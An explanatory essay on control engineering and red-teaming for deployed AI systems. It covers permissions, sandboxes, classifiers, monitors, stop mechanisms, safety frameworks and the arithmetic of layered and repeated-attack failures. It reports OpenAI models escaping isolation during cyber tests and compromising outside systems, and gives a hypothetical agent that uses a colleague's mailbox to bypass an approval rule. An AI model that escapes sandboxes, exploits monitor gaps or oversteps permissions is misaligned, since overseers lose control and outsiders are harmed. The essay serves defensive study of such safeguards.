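# Control engineering and red-teaming as limits on deployed AI systems

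## What constraint measures are and how they differ from alignment

In AI safety, control engineering means designing, building and running limits on what an AI system can output, reach or do. Red-teaming is the authorised attempt to make an AI system or its safeguards fail, in order to find and fix the failures. Both borrow heavily from computer security. Neither addresses how to make an AI system inclined to behave well, which is the question alignment researchers work on.

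"Control engineering" here means the work of people who build permissions and filters for AI systems, mostly in the way security engineers work. "Control" also has an older meaning in engineering, the mathematics of regulating a machine by feedback, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants AI safety to adopt that mathematics because many current methods give evidence of safety under specific conditions but no formal guarantee beyond them, which is a fair criticism.

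### Deployed models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these by training the model to predict a huge body of writing, then training it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. A model is deployed once its developer lets people use it, whether they are customers or the developer's own staff.

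Users seldom interact with a model directly. Other software checks who is making the request, adds standing instructions, passes the request to the model and decides what happens to the reply. This software does more in an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hours. Because the model can only produce text requesting an action such as sending an email, an engineer can add a check before the software carries it out.

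Only the people who run the software around a model can apply constraint measures there. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control the software that other people use to run it.

### Options and dispositions

A constraint measure limits what an AI system can output, reach or do, and is meant to work regardless of the system's dispositions. Alignment work instead tries to shape those dispositions so that the system behaves as its developers and users intend. The word "safeguard" covers both, since it means any measure against harm from a model, whether developers train it into the model or place it around the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word this way, counting alignment as a safeguard alongside monitoring and security measures.

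The contrast goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared an AI's developer to a sponsor who wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, he held that developers could not rely on observing the AI's behavior, which left two families of methods. Capability control restricts what the AI can do (EA Forum, *Capability control method*), while motivation selection influences what it wants to do (EA Forum, *Motivation selection method*).

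Some of Bostrom's capability controls are still recognisable in current measures. "Boxing", which minimises contact between the AI and the outside world, continues in the use of sandboxes, isolated computing environments that restrict what the software running in them can reach. "Tripwires" are tests that trigger a shutdown if the system crosses some boundary. They resemble monitoring, in which people or automated tools review a system's activity and can raise an alert or stop it.

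Bostrom's incentive methods fit less well as constraint measures. He counted arranging an AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating as a form of capability control. But a reward influences only a system that wants it, so incentives depend on the AI's dispositions, which constraint measures are supposed to do without. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes restricting an AI's options for harmful behaviour from shaping its incentives in other ways, such as making cooperation more attractive to it. Constraint measures include only the restrictions, so the term is narrower than Bostrom's "capability control".

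Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email so it can answer customers and chase late invoices. An employee who is about to leave for a competitor asks the agent to gather every customer contract in the mailbox and send them to a private address.

If alignment has worked, the agent declines. Its training has disposed it to treat the bulk removal of a firm's contracts as something the firm would not want, and it says so. The agent had access to the contracts throughout, so their safety depended on its unwillingness to send them and its ability to see what the employee intended. If the employee had offered a plausible reason, even a perfectly well-disposed agent might have sent them.

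Now suppose that the agent is willing. Three measures could still stop it, and none of them requires the agent to have good intentions. The company may never have given the agent's account the right to send attachments to outside addresses, so the command returns an error. A classifier, a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or internal activity as allowed or not, may label the outgoing message as data theft and block it. If neither of these works, a monitor may detect that the agent has opened forty contracts unrelated to any customer's question and end the run.

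Carlsmith treats an AI's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment. Within the environment, he distinguishes oversight from more static barriers, like the guards and bars of a prison. The missing permission is a static barrier, which requires no judgement and blocks the action in advance. The classifier and the monitor are forms of oversight, which can misjudge an action. Oversight can also be too limited or too slow. Carlsmith lists "oversight scarcity", where checking enough actions takes too many resources, and "oversight latency", where the response comes after the damage. If the agent had been sending each contract as it found it, a monitor that stopped the run at the fortieth would have protected only the remaining contracts.

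Constraints can also block legitimate requests, which is called false refusal. The company's lawyer, who needs to send one of those contracts to an outside firm, is stopped by the same missing permission as the thief. An overly cautious agent makes false refusals too, but no explanation will change a fixed permission. The company could loosen this restriction and rely more on the classifier and the monitor, or it could keep all three. Using several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm is called defence in depth.

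Builders intend constraints to hold "whatever the system is disposed to do", though they may not achieve this. Withholding a permission works regardless of what the agent wants, but it can fail if the agent is skilled enough to find a route to the outside that the company forgot to close. Carlsmith regards this as the central difficulty for the whole approach, because an advanced AI might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. People disagree about how much effort constraints deserve given this difficulty.

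A forum post, *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, distinguishes the two by whether they change the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects its actions. Alignment changes the policy directly, for instance through better-specified rewards. Control leaves the policy as it is and relies on tools like monitoring, capability limits, a kill switch and a restricted environment. This gives four possible cases, since the email agent may be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and either constrained or unconstrained. The post suggests that people might do very well with a trustworthy, unconstrained agent but still worry about the rare damaging mistake.

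The four cases show how little a clean record proves. An agent that has never sent a contract to an outsider may be honest, or it may never have had permission to send one. Finding out which requires testing the agent and the limits separately, which is hard because in practice the two come together. Carlsmith finds the distinction between control and alignment intuitive and important, but he cautions about applying it to the real world.

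### Two borderline cases

Refusal training rewards a model for declining dangerous requests. A user who asks how to make a nerve agent fails to get instructions whether the model declines or a classifier cuts off the reply. People who classify safeguards by their effect therefore tend to describe refusal training as another barrier. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) describes testers who try to subvert a model's "built-in defenses or guardrails", terms that would also suit a physical barrier.

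People who classify by mechanism see refusal training differently, because it changes how readily the model answers but typically leaves the knowledge in the parameters. A user who gets past the refusal gets the answer. Refusal training is alignment by the definitions above, and is treated as such below.

Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that a test counts as safeguard failures. When they attack a finished product, refusal training, classifiers and any other safeguards all affect the rate, so a low rate does not show which of them stopped the attacks. CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one and using the difference to measure the guardrails' effect. A developer could similarly isolate the effect of its constraints by keeping the model's refusal training intact and testing it with the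 outer layers on and then off.

Removing dangerous material from training data is the harder case. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text on dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons, before training their models. The models kept their general abilities but scored low on proxy tests for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the models further to try to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

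Data filtering counts as a constraint measure here because it limits a model's output whatever the model's disposition, even though it produces a different model rather than placing something around an existing one. Bostrom listed limits on an AI's information under capability control, as a form of what he called "stunting", and Carlsmith puts "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a model that already has it, in the same category. Their reasoning seems right, since a model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot explain it, however willing it may be.

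Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model is an unusual constraint because no one can lift it for a trusted biologist or tighten it right after an incident, as they could with a permission. But it stays in place wherever the parameters are copied, so it is one of the few constraints that the developer of an open-weight model can use at all. Its effectiveness depends on what the model can recover by other means. Bostrom warned that a strong AI may infer a great deal from little information. A weaker one with a web browser could look up what it lacks, unless another constraint prevents it.

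### Control engineers and red-teamers

Control engineers decide which permissions an agent gets, build the sandboxes, train the classifiers and run the monitoring. They first need a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what means, and to what end. If the company with the email agent is worried about a departing employee with an ordinary account, it will restrict outgoing attachments. That restriction may be useless against a software supplier with access to the server, because the supplier could remove it.

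Red-teamers act as the people or systems that the threat model describes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the National Security Agency was using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same purpose. Few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

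The term "red team" has a looser meaning in AI than in computer security, where it usually means a group that tries to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. CSET notes that many people in AI take it to mean a group of testers who try to get a model to produce unwanted outputs, and that there is no settled practice for doing so. Majumdar and colleagues think this is far too narrow and want red teams to examine the whole system, including the organisation that builds it. Their point is especially relevant to constraint measures. The email agent's missing permission is not part of the model, so a red team that receives only the model can learn whether the agent would try to send the contracts, but not whether it would be able to.

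Red-teaming and control engineering are each of little use without the other. CSET observes that red-teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one leaves open whether a better attacker would have succeeded. Engineers have to improve security by acting on the findings, which Majumdar and colleagues say involves tracking each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix has not caused a new problem. Without this process, they say, red-teaming is only for show. Engineers have designed against the attacks they thought of, so they need someone else to think of others. When OpenAI paused part of its model training for two weeks in 2026, it used the time partly to harden its research environments and red-team them.

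### Two kinds of pressure

Constraint measures come under pressure from people who try to misuse a system, as the departing employee did, and from capable systems, which may pursue their tasks past the limits their operators have set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) pairs the two as "misuse and misalignment".

The second case can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose a manager tells the email agent to get a contract signed by Friday. Large contracts require approval from a director, who is on leave, so the rule prevents the agent from meeting the deadline. The agent then finds that it can also send from a colleague's mailbox, where the rule does not apply.

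According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents with a long-running model had also led OpenAI to pause that model's internal deployment. The company then used both constraint and alignment measures. It introduced monitoring that follows a whole run, and took steps to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal.

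A safeguard may work well against a person who misuses a system but badly against an agent that oversteps, or the reverse. A person who misuses a chat service works from outside, sees only the replies, and can try again with a different request. An agent that oversteps is already inside, with whatever access its task required. A classifier that screens users' requests is a reasonable defence against the person, but it would have correctly passed the manager's instruction about Friday. A sandbox can confine an agent to its own part of a network, but it does not stop a person who wants only a page of dangerous instructions.

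## What developers' documents say about the measures in use

Much of the public evidence about constraint measures in working systems comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI published a good deal of it in the second half of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and after early tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Its post of 18 August names monitoring, security measures and alignment as safeguards, of which only the first two are constraint measures. The company reports some of the drawbacks of these two measures as well as their effects.

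### Research, internal use and public release

OpenAI changes the limits on a model over its life. In November the company divided that life into three stages: research, use by its own employees, and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

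OpenAI isolates models most strictly during research. A long Japanese summary of the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the company's reasons. These models may not have finished their safety training. Researchers also run some of them on a larger scale than the public product allows, and OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm in these conditions, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

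Employees then use the model for real work outside isolation, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Public release adds users who want to cause harm. At that stage, OpenAI also brings in outside testers for its most capable models and investigates suspicious users. The model gains more access at each stage and OpenAI relies more on its disposition, so isolation is mainly a safeguard during research.

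### Account checks and restricted access

Some of the limits restrict who can use a capability before any request is made. OpenAI offers its strongest capabilities in two sensitive fields only to people it has vetted. Security professionals get access through a programme called Daybreak, and life scientists through a model called Rosalind. OpenAI counts both among its protections because they leave fewer attackers able to use those capabilities.

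Vetting provides information that the request itself often lacks. A security engineer and a criminal may use the same words to ask a model to find the flaws in the same program, and a classifier that relies only on those words cannot reliably tell them apart. The company's reviewers can look at who the applicant is and where they work. The burden falls mostly on legitimate users, who have to apply and wait, and some of whom may be wrongly turned down. A defender at a small firm with no research record is probably the most likely to be wrongly turned down.

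### Classifiers on requests and replies

OpenAI's classifiers screen users' requests and the model's actions, and block those they label dangerous. They cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI configures them the same way for its employees as for the public, which makes sense because employees can misuse a model too.

Running a classifier on every exchange takes computing power. It also causes false refusals, which can outnumber the dangerous requests even when the classifier is accurate. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are dangerous and that a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. It will refuse about 1,000 harmless requests, or ten for every dangerous one. Making the classifier more lenient reduces that number but lets more dangerous requests through. OpenAI's August post gives a figure for the cost of monitoring but not for false refusals,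 so readers cannot judge how the company has balanced false refusals against missed dangerous requests.

### Agent permissions and human approval

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes many existing safety controls for agents as working one action at a time. The software blocks an action if the company's rules forbid it and asks the user for explicit approval if the action is sensitive.

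OpenAI's employees work under a version of this when they use Codex, the company's programming agent. By default, they have to use Auto-Review, a feature that flags operations that look risky and hands them back to the employee. As part of the August changes, OpenAI also cut down on "standing privileges", which are permissions that an account or program keeps even when its current task doesn't need them. This leaves agents with fewer permissions to abuse.

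Approval steps require people's attention. An employee who leaves an agent to work overnight may find that it stopped at ten in the evening to wait for an answer. An employee who gets forty approval requests a day may start agreeing without reading them, and then the approval step no longer restricts much.

In OpenAI's view, the larger problem is that actions can each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved. A model that works for days has many chances to take such a series of actions, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session.

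### Sandboxes and network limits

OpenAI's engineers run the sandboxes and network limits, and made their most expensive changes to them. Since August the company has required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code, and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It designed the network controls so that a single compromised program or supporting service would not give a model unauthorised internet access. Engineers also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, because these can connect programs that ought to be separate.

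By November there were three barriers around research models. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) keeps its work apart from the physical machine, and a boundary around the whole cluster of computers cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier (most capable) models without live internet access, in what its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "an offline world". OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

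The company says these standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The August post shows what caused the delays. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then had to decide case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments, and safety and alignment research had priority. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the cost, but a company competing to release models first has little reason to exaggerate its delays.

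Much of this isolation ends when employees start using the model. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. A network boundary gives little protection when the model needs access to both sides of it. OpenAI therefore tests the model before giving employees access. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and others replay records of past Codex sessions to see how the new model tends to behave. The company needs these tests, which are largely about the model's disposition, because the barrier it is about to remove did not depend on how the model was inclined to act.

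### Monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring runs a check that uses little computing power on everything, then applies more computationally intensive checks to whatever looks suspicious. In the August version, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, its written reasoning where that is available, and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. By late October, the system had four automated layers backed by human responders, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

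OpenAI quickly expanded its monitoring. Before the summer, it monitored mainly the work it thought riskiest and left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered every use with tools. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its frontier models, and every internal use with tools.

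Speed matters as much as coverage, because an alarm may come too late to prevent damage, which is Carlsmith's worry about "oversight latency". OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everybody met these targets, an agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a concern, in addition to any time before detection.

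Staff may miss these goals. In one September case, they took about two and a half hours to stop a run after the monitors had flagged it. OpenAI now responds to the most obvious kind of breach automatically. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.

OpenAI estimated in its August post that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The total overhead depends on how much of the company's inference is monitored. If half were, monitoring would add 10% to the compute used for all inference. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say what share it monitors, though a spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. The 20% figure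 is an average, and the company warns that the overhead varies substantially between jobs. The figure also predates the November expansion, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how much compute OpenAI now uses for monitoring.

Monitoring fits the definition of a constraint measure less well than a sandbox does. A constraint is supposed to work whatever the model's goals are, but some monitoring depends on the model's cooperation. OpenAI assesses what it calls a model's monitorability, and gives the example that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The classifiers that inspect internal activity reduce the dependence on cooperation, because they do not need the model to put its intentions into words.

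When employees give a model long tasks, the OpenAI monitor that reviews the whole session can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue if they judge the alarm false. A false alarm therefore takes only a few minutes of one person's time. This works when the agent oversteps and the user means well, but it would do little about the departing employee with the customer contracts, who would tell the agent to continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often without need, but has not said how many needless interruptions there were.

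The company also investigates how public users have already used its models. AI agents and human reviewers search for people who may be using the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. Because they can gather evidence across several accounts, they may see patterns that no single conversation would show. They can close an account to prevent further harm, but they can't take back what the user has already obtained.

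### Stopping a model

A monitor's alarm is of little use if nobody can stop the model. Stopping a model used to be difficult in research, because researchers write their own programs to run models and a company cannot count on every program having a working stop function. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

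The system controls permission to run. Before a model produces output, the infrastructure checks that the job still has permission, and it stores the result for a short time to avoid constant checks. After staff withdraw permission, the model can keep running briefly on the stored result, which accounts for the 35-second delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop as well. Engineers call this failing closed, and its drawback is that a fault in the safety system can halt harmless research.

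Thirty-five seconds is about 1% of the hour that the August targets allow for raising and checking an alarm. Reducing it to zero would barely change the total time in a case that needed human judgement. The reduction would matter more where the pause is automatic, as it is when a research model reaches the internet.

### Capability thresholds and required safeguards

No company applies all these measures to every model, since a weak model does not justify the cost. Developers decide how much protection a model needs through safety frameworks, published policies that match safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each.

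| Area | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |
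| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches a High threshold needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before public release, and in cybersecurity it needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

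OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. Acting as if a model has capabilities that cannot be ruled out is a sensible precaution, because tests can miss them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing, slowed work on Astra and suspended internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, including some of Astra's. This was the first time it had paused aspects of development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two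 weeks* (2026).

The framework clearly had some effect, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its commitment. The text calls for a halt to further development. In August, OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra because that work met the new security requirements, and it stopped other work. A defender of the company could argue that those requirements were the missing Critical standard, so the condition for resuming had been met. The framework does not settle this, and OpenAI interprets its own commitment.

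OpenAI can also release a model it has rated Critical. By November it had given that rating for cybersecurity to both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and both were on the market. The thresholds determine when the company must have strong safeguards, so much depends on how it decides whether they are strong enough. It has sometimes decided that they were not, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet the company's safety standards.

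Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, sets of security and deployment measures that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed those measures, and OpenAI later reasoned similarly about Astra. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Once a model reaches a relevant level, the framework's September 2025 version requires a review of the safety argument before public release. It requires that review before large-scale internal use only for models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's review before internal use, as the company described it in November 2026, is not limited to one kind of capability.

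At least twelve companies had published a safety framework by November 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that these frameworks share several features, including conditions for halting development, plans for when to test, and an intention to measure a model's full abilities. METR adds that each framework takes its own approach to managing risk. Two companies with frameworks may therefore have made quite different commitments.

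A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework. The website TensorFeed reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That document covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This is a much lower threshold than in OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

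### Evidence that the safeguards are sufficient

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place and does not deploy a model if that risk is unacceptable. To make this estimate, OpenAI needs some idea of how well the safeguards work. A company's documents are good evidence of what safeguards it has built, since it designed them, and a published commitment gives employees and regulators something to hold it to, but neither shows how often the safeguards fail.

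OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company calls its proposal an aspiration, and doubts that a safety case for AI can easily be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

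The evidence OpenAI published in July for its session monitor falls well short of that standard. The company took a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved and replayed them with the new safeguards on. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low in severity. OpenAI chose the sessions and judged the severity itself, and it warned that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing twice. It did not report how many actions the monitor missed or how many harmless sessions the monitor interrupted.

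## What calculation and proof can show about layered safeguards

A developer that has measured the error rates of its safeguards can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much harm the whole set would let through and how many false alarms it would raise. The accuracy of these estimates depends on their assumptions. The most troublesome assumption is independence, meaning that the outcome of one event does not change the odds of another.

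### Layers and shared causes

Suppose a company uses three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack does harm only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Defence in depth is appealing because three mediocre safeguards could then protect as well as one very good one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the calculation to ten layers, which would let through one attack in ten billion. But they point out that if the ten layers always fail together, 10% of attacks still get through, the same as with a single layer.

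Real safeguards are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose that all three fail together on 1% of attacks, perhaps because they share a server that sometimes goes down, and that each still misses 10% overall. Each safeguard then misses about 9.1% of the remaining attacks. If those misses are independent, all three miss another 0.07% of all attacks. The total is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the earlier estimate, although each safeguard's own miss rate is unchanged.

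A fourth safeguard that also missed 10%, and also failed whenever the server did, would only reduce the total miss rate from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving the server failures instead would reduce it to 0.59%. A company in this position gains much more from finding out what its layers share than from adding another.

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem, which they call common-cause failure, for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that it can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems. Its examples include the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, which lost both its main and auxiliary feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor.

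Software has the same problem. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on the same million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

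Ron and his co-authors then grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs. Voting removed two thirds of the failures, so redundancy was still worthwhile, but the independence calculation greatly exaggerated its benefit.

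For two safeguards that check the same input, the effect of overlap has an exact formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that pass both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. With two miss rates of 10%, the result is 1% plus 9% times ρ. A moderate correlation of 0.3 therefore gives 3.7%, almost four times the independent figure. The second safeguard still helps as long as it blocks anything that the first lets through.

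Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked seven safeguards placed around small open-weight models. When they estimated the strength of the whole stack from tests of one safeguard at a time, the estimate was too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It was also too optimistic about false refusals, predicting 60% on a set of harmless requests when the actual rate was 83%. Nearly all of the protection came from one classifier, which cut the attackers' success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference on their own. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past that classifier 19% of the time. These models are old and weak, so the percentages probably do not apply to current products, but attacking the whole stack seems to be the only way to learn how strong it is.

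Developers who build safeguards out of language models may give them a shared cause of failure without noticing. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this concern to software security, where similar models may write, defend and test a program, and all overlook the same flaw. OpenAI runs the same risk when it has its own models test its research environments. A person or model with a different background would probably find more of the flaws those models miss than another copy of the same model would.

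### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 5.7%, which one attack reached in a controlled test, the chance of at least one success is 44% in ten attempts and more than 99% in a hundred. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that even at a 1% rate, the chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts.

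An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Under the formula, that is 6.7% per attempt. A company could report either number for the same safeguard, and most readers would think the safeguard much stronger if they saw 6.7%.

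The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sensibly reports both the share of individual attempts that worked and the share of test scenarios in which any attempt worked. Individual attempts to get help with cyberattacks or influence operations rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could get past the safeguards in most scenarios. The search succeeded in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios.

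Real attempts are not independent, partly because targets differ in difficulty, so the formula's prediction can be too high or too low. Suppose that an attack works half the time on a tenth of targets and never on the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 40% in ten attempts. The true average is just under 10%, because more attempts don't help against the other nine tenths of targets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds a milder version of this effect in language models that attempt the same problems many times. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across problems improves much more slowly because a few are very hard.

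Figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar slowdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The formula's prediction is close to the measured rate at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
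|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, since their tenth attempt is likely to be better than their first. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-copies of one attack, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. It recommends that testers choose the number of attempts in advance, so that they cannot stop when the results look good. A test with a fixed set of attacks may well show the slowdown in the table and still underestimate a patient attacker.

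Developers can also limit n, the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attack that works 5.7% of the time has about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once on that account, assuming attempts are independent. This limit helps only to the extent that opening another account is difficult.

### Clean test results

Testers who find no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a safeguard passes all of 300 random trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

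A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. That is feasible for an automated check on a classifier, but hardly for a test that involves human experts.

Ron and his co-authors' experiment illustrates how little can be learned from a small test that a program passes without failures. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the main trial, which puts the failure rate below about 1.5%. The programs then failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, or 0.04%. This was within the limit, but 200 tests could not have distinguished them from perfect programs.

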